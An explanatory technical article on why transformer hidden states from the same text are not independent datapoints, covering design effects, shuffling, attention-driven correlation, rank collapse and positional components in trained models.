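# Why transformer hidden states are not independent datapoints: position, attention and shared context

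## Hidden states and the assumption of independent datapoints

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it has a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state or activation. This vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and thousands in large ones. Much of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from statistical analysis of large collections of hidden states. Researchers average hidden states, train classifiers on them, estimate how many dimensions they fill, break them up into recurring directions and use them to predict recordings of human brain activity.

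Most of these methods come from a branch of statistics that assumes datapoints are independent draws from a single distribution, an assumption that hidden states from the same text violate. This can ruin a result or hardly affect it, and telling which requires identifying exactly how the assumption fails.

### How a text becomes vectors

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, most often with byte-pair encoding. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, adds the symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and "the" forms later. After many thousands of merges, common words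 are single tokens and rare words are split into several.

The model itself works on vectors, so its first step is a lookup: every entry in the vocabulary has a learned vector. Models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, add a second vector that depends only on the token's position, meaning its index in the text counted from the first token. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, write this starting point, layer 0, as

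> hidden state at position t = W e_t + p_t

where e_t is a list of zeros with a single one that marks which token it is, W is the matrix of token vectors, and p_t is the vector for the position. (Many newer models leave p_t out and bring position in during attention.)

Each layer then updates every token's vector. Part of the update comes from a small network that acts on each vector separately. The rest comes from attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. For the token at position t, attention computes a weight a(t, s) for each token s that it may draw on. The weight is large where a vector computed from token t, the query, lines up with a vector computed from token s, the key, and the weights for one t add up to 1. The layer then adds a weighted average to the vector at t:

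> change at t = a(t, 1) v_1 + a(t, 2) v_2 + … + a(t, t) v_t

Here v_s is a third vector, computed from the current hidden state of token s. A layer usually computes many such averages in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

The sum stops at t because models that generate text use causal masking, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero. These models are trained to predict each next token, and the task would be trivial if that token were already in the average. As Cagnetta and Acevedo point out, the hidden state at position 1 therefore depends only on the first token, at every layer. By position 500, a hidden state can depend on 500 tokens. In models without the mask, such as Google's BERT (2018), each hidden state can depend on the whole text.

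### A table with 500,000 rows

Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each through a model and stores the hidden states of one layer in a table. The table has 500,000 rows, one per token, and a column for each coordinate. Analysts often don't record which text and position each row came from, since standard clustering and regression routines don't use that information. The software then treats the number of rows as the sample size.

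That is correct if the rows are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.: every row comes from the same distribution, and no row carries information about another. In symbols, the joint probability of all N rows is a product in which the same function P appears N times:

> P(x_1, …, x_N) = P(x_1) · P(x_2) · … · P(x_N)

Berman and Stapleton's entropy calculation illustrates what the assumption permits, though for tokens rather than hidden states. In general, the probability of finding a given token has two further indices, one for the text and one for the position. Once they assume i.i.d. tokens, they drop both indices because they "convey no extra information". An analyst who leaves the text and position columns out of a table of hidden states makes the same assumption, usually without stating it.

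The word "dependent" can mislead here. With fixed weights, a hidden state is a deterministic function of the text. Once the analyst has picked the text there is nothing random left, and it makes no sense to ask whether rows 17 and 18 of that particular text are independent. Randomness enters when the analyst draws the text from some large population of texts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark in this way, as a draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Over the draw of texts, rows 17 and 18 are two functions of the same random object, and they are dependent if, across many draws, the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. Hidden states from two independently drawn texts are independent, all 500 of one against all 500 of the other, because nothing passes between separate runs of the model. So the text is the unit that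 an analyst can draw independently, and the token is not. (Even this needs some care with scraped collections, which contain near-copies and many pages from the same site.)

### Where the assumption fails

The i.i.d. assumption fails for hidden states in three ways, and each can occur without the others.

The distribution of hidden states changes with position, most obviously at the first token. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, collected hidden states from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and discarded every token whose vector at any layer was more than twenty times as long as the batch average. Almost all of the discarded tokens were the first of their sequence. After the first token, the distribution keeps changing more gradually. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, collected the hidden states at each position from many texts and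 estimated how many dimensions they fill. The estimate rose steadily along the text. Hidden states are therefore not stationary, meaning that their statistics depend on position in the text and not just on the distance between two tokens.

Attention makes one token's vector a function of other tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo observed this in a small transformer that they trained on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence. One symbol at the top produces two, these produce four, and so on down to the tokens. At layer 0, each hidden state represents only its own token. After one layer, the hidden state at position 2 represents the symbol that produced tokens 1 and 2 together. After two layers, the hidden state at position 4 represents a symbol that covers the first four tokens.

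The tokens of a text are related even before any layer acts on them, because they share a topic, an author and a format. A text that contains "goalkeeper" at position 40 is more likely than most to contain "penalty" at position 300. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models this by assuming that two kinds of variables lie behind each token: local ones, which change from token to token, and global ones, such as the speaker's intent and style, which stay roughly constant over a sequence. The hidden states at two positions are therefore correlated at layer 0, before any attention. Cagnetta and Acevedo derive that if the token vectors are close to perpendicular and equally long, this correlation reduces to the probability that the same token appears at both positions, minus the probability that two unrelated draws match.

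Tokenisation also affects how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The letters in a word are heavily dependent, and merging them into one token puts that dependence inside the token instead of between tokens. Berman and Stapleton found that more merges bring the tokens closer to the i.i.d. case in terms of local dependence. Merging neighbouring letters does not remove the dependence created by a topic that runs through the whole text.

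Attention and shared content both produce correlated rows, but changing one word in a text separates the two mechanisms. Replacing token 3 and running the model again can change the hidden state at position 200 through attention. Shared content has no such effect, because the article's subject caused both "goalkeeper" and "penalty" to appear, and the first word did not cause the second. In real text, both mechanisms contribute to the correlation. When Lubana and colleagues projected a hidden state onto the space spanned by the hidden states of the preceding 500 tokens, the projection accounted for up to 80% of its variance, which includes the effects of both attention and shared content. That figure also somewhat overstates the context's contribution, since 500 vectors span a good part of a space with a few thousand dimensions and would capture some variance of almost any vector.

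### What dependent rows are worth

Survey statisticians and medical researchers met this problem long ago, with pupils in schools and patients in clinics. Their basic measure is the intraclass correlation, rho, which is the correlation between two datapoints from the same group, here two tokens from the same text. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* equivalently defines rho as the variance between groups divided by the total variance, which is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them.

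The effect on an average follows from counting pairs. Take one number per row, for instance a single coordinate of the hidden state, and let its variance be V. Add up the m values from one text. The variance of the sum contains m terms of size V, one for each token, and m(m − 1) terms of size rho · V, one for each ordered pair of different tokens. That makes m · V · [1 + (m − 1) rho], where independent tokens would give m · V. The texts are independent of each other, so their variances simply add, and the bracket survives as the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of the overall average:

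> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) rho

The number of rows divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent datapoints that would give an equally precise average. For m = 500 and rho = 0.05 the design effect is about 26, so the analyst's 500,000 rows are worth about 19,300. The same table of 1,000 texts gives very different figures as rho varies:

| rho | design effect | effective sample size | true standard error ÷ naive one |
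|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 334,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 83,500 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 19,300 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 22 |

A rho of 0.01 has a negligible effect in small groups but a substantial one in large groups. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that it increases the standard error by a factor of 1.04 with 10 people per group, 1.41 with 100, and 3.31 with 1,000. Tokens are grouped by text, so an analyst who collects a thousand tokens from each text has groups as large as the largest in that example.

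The formula also shows that collecting more texts can help much more than collecting longer ones. With a fixed number of texts, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of texts divided by rho, which is 20,000 in the example. Texts of 500 tokens already come within 4% of that limit. Doubling their length raises the effective sample size only from 19,300 to 19,600, while doubling the number of texts doubles it. Keeping only 50 tokens from each text, at the same rho, cuts the number of rows to a tenth but preserves three quarters of the effective sample size.

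Rho depends on which quantity the analyst measures, so a table of hidden states has no single rho. Whether a text is in French is the same for all of its tokens, so rho is 1 and 500,000 rows give only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that if everyone in a practice were identical, measuring a second person there would add nothing. Whether a token is a comma varies mostly within texts, so its rho should be close to zero. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates and infinitely many directions that combine them, some of which vary with the language or topic and others with the punctuation. Medical researchers handle this variation in rho by publishing lists; *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* reports a separate intraclass correlation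 for each of 39 characteristics. A similar list for the hidden states of a few common models would be useful.

The design effect describes the variance of an average, and it's easy to apply it too broadly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests whose prompts come in families of paraphrases, and warns that putting the effective sample size into a binomial likelihood, as if it were a real count, is only a rough heuristic. For text, the formula also simplifies by using one rho for all pairs of tokens, although neighbours are usually more alike than tokens 400 places apart. Computing the effective sample size from the correlation at each distance avoids this simplification. The formula also doesn't capture the effect of position. If every text has 500 tokens, they all cover the same 500 positions, so a mean that drifts with position adds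 nothing to rho, however large the drift.

### Shuffling the rows, shuffling the input

Many pipelines shuffle the table of hidden states before using it. This is most common in training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents a large public set of these networks, shuffles hidden states in buckets of about a million. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a buffer of the same size, with the stated aim of avoiding unstable training. Zhuo and colleagues draw at random from a buffer so that each batch mixes tokens from many sequences.

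Shuffling the rows in this way, after the model has computed the hidden states, does not make them independent. Neighbouring rows in the analyst's shuffled table come from the same text only about once in a thousand times. With rho at 0.05, the correlation between neighbouring rows therefore falls to about 0.00005, which no plot of the table will reveal. But the table still contains the same 500,000 vectors, each with 499 others from its own text. The average over the table has the same value and the same error as before, and the effective sample size is still 19,300. Shuffling only removes the information carried by the order of the rows. Statisticians call such rows exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, but exchangeable rows can still be strongly dependent.

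Shuffling still helps when training in small batches. A batch of 4,000 consecutive rows from the unshuffled table is eight complete texts, worth about 150 independent rows. A batch of 4,000 from the shuffled table has a design effect of only 1.2 and is worth about 3,300, so each training step uses a much less noisy average. These effective sizes can't be added across batches, because the same 1,000 texts recur in every batch. The table yields 125 batches, and 125 times 3,300 is far more than the 19,300 independent rows the whole table is worth.

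Shuffling rows also discards any information in their order. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracks the signal along a dictionary direction once the direction becomes active, and finds that the signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control.

Input shuffling, by contrast, mixes the order of the tokens before the model processes them. Every token then has new predecessors, so attention averages over different vectors and the hidden states change. Shuffling within each text removes the grammar but mostly keeps the topic, since the words are the same, while shuffling across texts removes the topic as well. In both cases the model still uses attention, so the hidden states of one run still depend on shared inputs. Input shuffling serves as an experimental control, but it would be a poor way to repair a dataset, because the model has to process scrambled text.

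### What rests on independence

Dependence between rows doesn't change the expected value of a plain average. The average still converges to the right value as the number of texts grows, though at a different speed. The same holds for the training loss of a sparse autoencoder, which is an average over rows. When benchmark questions come in related groups, Miller keeps the ordinary mean as the estimate and corrects only the standard error. The number of texts has to grow, because more tokens from the same 1,000 texts only bring the analyst closer to the average of those texts, which may differ from the average the analyst wants.

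The usual standard error, which divides the variance by the number of rows, is too small on grouped data. Miller recomputed it for benchmark scores with a formula that accounts for groups. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has each mathematics question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, and working back through the design effect gives a rho of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These results are for scores, not hidden states, and the groups are far smaller than a 500-token text.

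Held-out scores also rely on independence. A researcher trains a classifier on some rows and tests it on others to measure its performance on new data. If rows from the same text appear in both sets, the classifier can score well by recognising the text. The researcher can prevent this by keeping all rows from each text in the same set.

Statistics pooled over positions require the rows to be identically distributed. A mean or covariance matrix computed from all rows describes a mixture of 500 distributions, one per position, and a few first tokens with vectors twenty times as long as the rest can dominate either statistic. Adding more texts doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the mixture more precise.

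Some methods, including several estimators of dimension, assume that the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours reflect how densely the distribution fills the space around it. But in a table of hidden states, the nearest neighbour may be the hidden state of the next token in the same text, and the distance to it then reflects how fast the model's state changes along the text.

Finally, a fitted model can have independence built into it. Lubana and colleagues read the training objective of a sparse autoencoder in Bayesian terms. The objective sums, over tokens, a reconstruction error and a penalty on using many directions. A penalty that is a sum over tokens corresponds to a prior probability that is a product over tokens, with the same factor for each token. Under that prior, the sets of active dictionary directions are i.i.d. across tokens, so the directions active at one token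 carry no information about those active at the next, and the number of active directions has the same distribution at position 5 as at position 500. The data can outweigh a prior, so how much this one shapes the dictionaries that researchers obtain is an empirical question.

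## An untrained transformer given independent tokens

An untrained transformer has random weights, and researchers can feed it vectors drawn independently from one distribution instead of text. These vectors are exactly i.i.d., with no shared topic, author or grammar to link them. Any dependence among the hidden states must therefore come from the architecture, and a single attention step is enough to create it.

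### One step of causal attention

Attention weights depend on how well queries align with keys. In an untrained network they barely align, so attention is close to a plain average. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analyzed a network with vectors of 768 numbers, 12 attention heads (the parallel averages of a layer) and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, following GPT-2. In their network, the score behind each attention weight has a variance of about 0.0079, so a typical weight is within about 9% of an even share.

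With even shares and causal masking, the attention output at position m is the mean of the first m values:

> o_m = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_m) / m

Take a single coordinate, and let the values be independent with mean zero and variance s². Their sum has variance m · s², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

> variance of o_m = s² / m

The output at a later position n contains the same m values and some new ones. Only the shared values contribute to the covariance. There are m of them, with weight 1/m in one output and 1/n in the other, which gives m · s² / (m · n) = s²/n. Dividing by the two standard deviations, s/√m and s/√n, gives the correlation:

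> correlation of o_m and o_n = √(m/n), for m < n

Positions 100 and 400 therefore correlate at 0.5, and the variance at position 400 is a quarter of the variance at position 100. One step has made the positions dependent on each other and made the distribution change with position. The correlation isn't stationary either, since it differs between pairs that are the same distance apart. Positions 10 and 20 correlate at 0.71, while positions 1,000 and 1,010 correlate at 0.995.

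This makes an average over a whole text much less precise. In units of s², the variances of 500 outputs add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8, while the variances and covariances together add up to about 993. The average therefore has about 146 times the variance calculated by assuming independence, and the 500 outputs are worth between three and four independent ones.

Real layers add the attention output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. This is called a residual connection, or skip connection. Adding the token's own vector lowers the correlation between positions. With Chi and colleagues' settings, averaged over random weights, the correlation between positions 100 and 400 falls from 0.5 to about 0.26, but the factor of 146 falls only to about 112.

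Early tokens cause most of this dependence because they appear in every later average. Over 500 positions, the weights on token 1 add up to 6.8, while token 500 has a total weight of 0.002. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how this bias toward early tokens grows with depth, as later layers attend to hidden states that already contain the early tokens.

The mean of o_m is zero at every position, so at this stage position affects only the spread. A nonlinear operation can turn a difference in spread into a difference in mean. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns a normally distributed variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ into one with a mean of about 0.4σ, so positions with a larger spread get a larger mean.

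### Attention in both directions

Models like BERT have no causal mask, so every token averages over the whole text. Suppose that the network also has no positional encoding, meaning nothing in its vectors or attention scores marks where a token stands. In the simplest version of such a layer, each of the n tokens in a text keeps its own value and adds a times the mean of all n values:

> y_i = v_i + a · (v_1 + … + v_n) / n

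Reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that a transformer of this kind accepts a string only if it accepts every reordering of it, and gives masking and position embeddings as the two common remedies. Since i.i.d. inputs have the same joint distribution in every order, the outputs do too. The outputs are therefore exchangeable and identically distributed, but they are still dependent because each contains the same mean.

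Any two outputs have a covariance of s²(2a + a²)/n. The 2a comes from each token's own value, which is also part of the mean. The variance of one output is the same amount plus s², so

> correlation of y_i and y_j = (2a + a²) / (n + 2a + a²)

For a = 1 the correlation is 3/(n + 3), or about 0.003 in a text of 1,000 tokens. An analyst estimating it from one pair of positions would need about 110,000 texts just to make the standard error as small as the correlation.

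But the average of all n outputs is (1 + a) times the average of the values. With a = 1, its variance is 4s²/n, about four times what it would be if the outputs were independent. The tiny correlation has this effect because it is present in every pair of outputs. The variance of a sum of 1,000 outputs is the sum of 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances, and at a correlation of 0.003 the covariances together contribute about three times as much as the variances. A pairwise correlation generally starts to matter for an average when it is about one divided by the number of tokens. For a method that uses one or two tokens per text, 0.003 is negligible.

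The simple formula somewhat overstates the effect in a real untrained layer, where a random matrix turns the mean to a direction unrelated to the token's own vector. The 2a terms average to zero over such matrices. For a = 1, the correlation then falls to 1/(n + 1), and the true variance is about twice the naive one.

### Position without positional encodings

In the causal case, the falling variance gives hidden states information about position that the input lacks. To test whether this information could be recovered, Chi and colleagues fed sequences of 512 random vectors to an untrained 12-layer causal network with frozen weights and no positional encodings. They then trained a small two-layer probing classifier to predict the position of each hidden state. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The classifier did better, and its error fell as the number of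 layers grew.

The signal in the variance survives layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Chi and colleagues explain that the rescaling fixes the average size over all coordinates, but the random weight matrices amplify the attention output more in some coordinates than in others. The attention output makes up more of the total at early positions, so the more amplified coordinates vary more there than at late positions. Late positions are harder to tell apart because s²/m flattens out, and the variance at position 401 is only 0.25% below that at position 400. With two-way attention, the variance is the same at every position, so this signal is absent.

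Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different carrier, the similarity of nearby vectors. They measure it by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Their score is the fraction of cases in which a token's vector is more similar to the nearer of two earlier tokens than to the farther one. Random vectors score about 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1. They trained six-layer networks with 10.6 million parameters on four tasks that require position, such as adding three-digit numbers and reversing a string of digits. They also scored how well the variance alone orders the tokens. The ranges below cover the four tasks:

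| | token vectors | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity, untrained | 0.47–0.49 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| similarity, trained | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.76–0.85 |
| variance, untrained | 0.45–0.55 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 |
| variance, trained | 0.22–0.74 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.61–0.95 | 0.43–0.85 |

In untrained networks, the two accounts describe different effects of the same averaging. Under uniform attention, the similarity between position k and an earlier position i is about √(i/k), which rises steadily as i approaches k, while the variance falls steadily at later positions. The accounts differ on what carries position information after training. By the last layer, variance orders the tokens no better than chance in some tasks, but similarity still orders them fairly well.

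Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict position from the hidden state itself, from its variance, or from its cosine similarity to the last vector in the text. Similarity worked best in almost every layer. In untrained networks the hidden state worked worst, which seems to contradict Chi and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, while Chi and colleagues drew all inputs from one distribution. Zuo and colleagues doubt that either variance or similarity fully explains how well their trained networks perform.

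Both signals depend on the starting conditions. When Zuo and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.2, which makes attention far less even, the similarity score after the first layer dropped from 0.97 to 0.55. The tokens also have to differ, because if a text repeats a single token, every weighted average of its value vectors is the same, whatever the weights. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves a more general limit: position that enters only through normalised attention scores can't replace an operation elsewhere in the network that reveals position.

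### How similarity grows with depth

Each layer averages vectors that earlier layers have already averaged, so tokens grow more alike with depth. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, analysed this for uniform two-way attention and a linear feed-forward network (the part of a layer that acts on each vector separately). Suppose the n input vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the attention output and the residual connection have equal strength. Their formulas then give, after L layers,

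> average similarity between two tokens = (2^L − 1) / (n + 2^L − 1)

For L = 1 this is the 1/(n + 1) found above. In this linear model, with independent inputs of mean zero, the same expression gives the correlation over draws of the input, so the design effect applies. For a text of 1,000 tokens:

| layers | similarity | independent tokens that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 500 |
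| 5 | 0.03 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The limit is rank collapse, in which all hidden states of a text point in the same direction and the matrix that holds them has rank 1. Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that without residual connections, this collapse is doubly exponential in the number of layers. In a small simulation with 32 tokens and six layers in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), the rank stayed at 32 with residual connections and fell to 1 without them. *Force without transmission* (2026) deliberately produced the collapse by weakening the residual connections of small transformers.

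Noci and colleagues showed that residual connections delay the collapse but don't prevent it in the limit of infinite depth. Dividing what each layer adds by the square root of the number of layers prevents it. Once all tokens look the same, the training signal for queries and keys vanishes, and the network can't learn where to attend.

In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) object that uniform attention assumes much of the result. They analysed standard softmax attention with random weights and perpendicular inputs. In this setting, each attention weight is an even share plus a random remainder, and the remainder's effect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the text's length. A single layer without a residual connection therefore pulls tokens together more strongly in longer texts. Subtracting the even share from every attention weight removes this effect.

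*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) gives the fullest current account. It analyses the softmax with tools from statistical physics, in the limit of very long texts and very wide vectors, and finds a critical scale for the initial query and key weights. Below this scale, attention spreads evenly and pushes the network toward rank collapse. Above it, tokens stay distinct, but each one attends to a few others determined by the random weights, which makes training unstable. Residual connections can't fix this second problem, so a workable network needs both small query and key weights and strong residual connections.

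In their update rule, the strength of the residual connection, α, controls the rate of collapse. If ρ is the similarity between tokens, one attention step with small query and key weights multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + σ²/α², where σ² is the scale of the value weights. When σ² and α are both 1, the ratio doubles at each layer, as in Noci and colleagues' model. Giorlandino and Goldt tested 60-layer BERT-style models with σ² = 0.2. Over 60 layers, attention alone multiplies the ratio by about 56,000 if α is 1, but by only 19 if α is 2. The model with α = 1 failed to train on a collection of short stories, while those with α = 1.5 and α = 2 succeeded.

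Other components also affect how quickly similarity rises. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, calculated that with 10% dropout, which sets a random tenth of the coordinates to zero during training, a ReLU feed-forward block lowers the similarity once it exceeds 0.65, so dropout keeps it from reaching 1. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) finds that a different feed-forward design damps similarity only mildly, while causal attention raises it at every layer. Normalising vectors before each attention step, as GPT-2 does, delays the collapse considerably compared with normalising them afterwards, as BERT does.

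In causal models, the collapse affects some positions more than others. The first token averages only over itself, and early tokens average over few others. Giorlandino and Goldt ran sequences of about 200 tokens through untrained causal networks with 50 layers. Their theory matched the similarities among the last 50 tokens but not those among the first 50.

### Cosine similarity and statistical correlation

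These similarities can't be used as values of rho in the design effect because they measure something else. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two hidden states, measured from the origin, and can be computed from a single text. Rho is the correlation of deviations from the average, taken over many texts with fixed weights. Noci and colleagues use a measure that is averaged over random initial weights with the text fixed, and *KiteNorm* (2026) adopts it.

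The measures agree in the derivations above because the values have mean zero. They disagree once hidden states share a constant component. A ReLU produces no negative numbers, so its output vectors all have a component in the same direction. By the formula that Giorlandino and Goldt use, a ReLU network without bias terms maps two perpendicular vectors to vectors with a cosine similarity of 1/π, about 0.32. This holds even if the two vectors come from independently drawn texts, whose hidden states are independent.

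Repeated tokens have a similar effect. Kedia and colleagues estimate how similar tokens are at the input by assuming that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word appears 1/n times as often as the most common one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two independent draws match a little over 1% of the time. These matches raise the average cosine similarity even though independent draws are uncorrelated.

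Cosine similarity can also miss strong dependence. Suppose all the hidden states in a text are shifted along one direction by a tenth of their length, one way if the text is in English and the opposite way if it is in French. This adds only 0.01 to the cosine similarity within a text, but if nothing else varies along that direction, the components of two hidden states from the same text along it have a correlation of 1.

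For the same reason, a cosine similarity of 1 after rank collapse doesn't determine how many independent datapoints a text provides. If the common vector differs between texts, all the tokens in a text count as one datapoint. If every text collapses to the same vector, the hidden states don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

### What training changes

Giorlandino and Goldt note that even the first training update changes the token vectors, through the residual connections, and breaks the symmetrical arrangement these formulas assume.

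Some of the untrained behaviour survives training. Chi and colleagues trained a 12-layer causal model with 162 million parameters and no positional encodings for 50,000 steps. In its lowest layer, attention remained close to uniform and the variance still fell with position much as predicted. The higher layers deviated from the theory. Kedia and colleagues found that the variance of hidden states still grew linearly with depth in a 48-layer model after 100,000 training steps, as their formulas predict for an untrained model. That result concerns the size of the vectors, but the correlation between tokens may change much more.

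The value √(m/n) therefore doesn't apply to trained models, and only the causal restriction holds regardless of the weights. With i.i.d. input, training could even restore independence, since a token that attends only to itself receives no information from the others.

Real text also violates the assumption that input tokens are independent, and the derivations can't separate the effect of shared content from that of attention. They can't predict the average hidden state at each position of a trained model or how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, so researchers have to measure both.

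## The average hidden state at each position

In an untrained causal network with even attention, position affects the spread of hidden states but not their average. In a trained model, position affects the average too. An analyst can measure this effect by averaging the hidden states at each position across many texts. If hidden states were identically distributed across positions, these averages would differ only by sampling noise.

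### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turn this comparison into a decomposition. For the hidden state of text c at position t, at one layer, they write

> h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. The positional component pos(t) is the average hidden state at position t across texts, minus μ. The text component ctx(c) is the average hidden state across the positions of text c, minus μ. The remainder resid(c, t) is what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the other three parts. This decomposition has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, a standard method for separating the effects of two factors, applied to each coordinate.

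For a single coordinate, two texts and three positions, it works like this:

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 | text average | text component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| text B | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| position average | 3 | 6 | 9 | μ = 6 | |
| positional component | −3 | 0 | +3 | | |

The first value of text A is 6, which splits into 6 − 3 + 2 + 1, so its remainder is 1. The remainders are 1, 0 and −1 for text A and −1, 0 and 1 for text B.

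When all texts have the same length, the variances of the parts add up to the total. In this table the total is 10.67, of which the positional component contributes 6 (56%), the text component 4 (38%) and the remainder 0.67 (6%).

At a single position, each text supplies only one row, so the i.i.d. assumption holds. The ordinary standard error is then correct, with the number of texts as the sample size.

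### The positional component in trained models

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, a 560-million-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM, and Llama 2 7B from Meta. They used about 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens from web pages, Wikipedia or computer code. They left out the first token of each sequence, which distorts such measurements, and the final layer, where the positional component is usually small. On web pages they found, averaged over layers:

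| model | how position enters | dimensions of positional component | relative norm | cosine with text component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | vector added at layer 0 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | vector added at layer 0 | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | distance penalty in attention | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotation of queries and keys | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The number of dimensions is the number of directions that stand out from noise, out of 768 to 4,096. Most of the variation lies in even fewer. Song and Zhong also computed the stable rank, which is the total variance of the positional component divided by its variance along its strongest direction. The stable rank is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2, so one direction accounts for about half of the variance, and close to 1 in most of the Llama 2 layers they list, where one direction accounts for nearly all of it.

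The positional component traces a smooth curve, often a spiral, when plotted along its two strongest directions, so neighbouring positions have similar averages. This smoothness comes from the training data as well as the architecture. In GPT-2, the ten lowest-frequency waves account for more than 99% of the pattern of similarities between positions. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on written-out additions, the same ten waves account for about half, and the pattern has visible breaks.

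A cosine of 0.05 means that the positional and text components are nearly perpendicular, at about 87 degrees. Song and Zhong give about 0.1 as the value for random vectors, so BLOOM and Llama 2 lie above that baseline. (They describe the measure once as an average over pairs and once as a maximum, which makes the comparison less certain.)

Song and Zhong don't report position's share of the total variance. They report a relative norm, which is the spread of the positional component along its strongest direction divided by the spread of all hidden states along theirs. Its square is a lower bound on position's share of the variance along the positional component's strongest direction, because the hidden states vary at least as much along their own strongest direction as along that one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the ratio on web pages is 0.98, so position accounts for at least 96% of the variance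 along that direction. On computer code, the ratio is 0.67 and the bound drops to 45%. For Llama 2, the bound is about 2%, which is too low to tell us much about the true share.

The text components cluster by document. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity is 0.44 for sequences cut from the same document and 0.10 for sequences from different documents. Windows cut from one long document are therefore not independent texts, just as hidden states from one sequence are not independent datapoints.

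### How position arises without position vectors

Llama 2 uses rotary position encoding, which adds no vector for position. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. BLOOM instead lowers attention scores as distance grows. Neither model should have a positional component at layer 0. BLOOM's relative norm at that layer is 0.012 or 0.013, close to the roughly 0.0125 that sampling noise alone would give with 6,400 sequences. In Llama 2, the relative norm rises from 0.04 at layer 0 to 0.15 after one layer.

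Uniform attention would leave the average the same at every position, as in the untrained network. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving certain tokens more attention is enough to make the average vary with position. (This is a different group from the one that proved rank collapse.) Suppose that a feature x varies between tokens with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that a token's attention score equals its x, and that the output is the attention-weighted average of x. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so the average output at position 1 is 0. At position 2, the token with the larger x gets more weight, so the average output is about 0.36. The average output keeps rising as more tokens become available, and levels off at 1.

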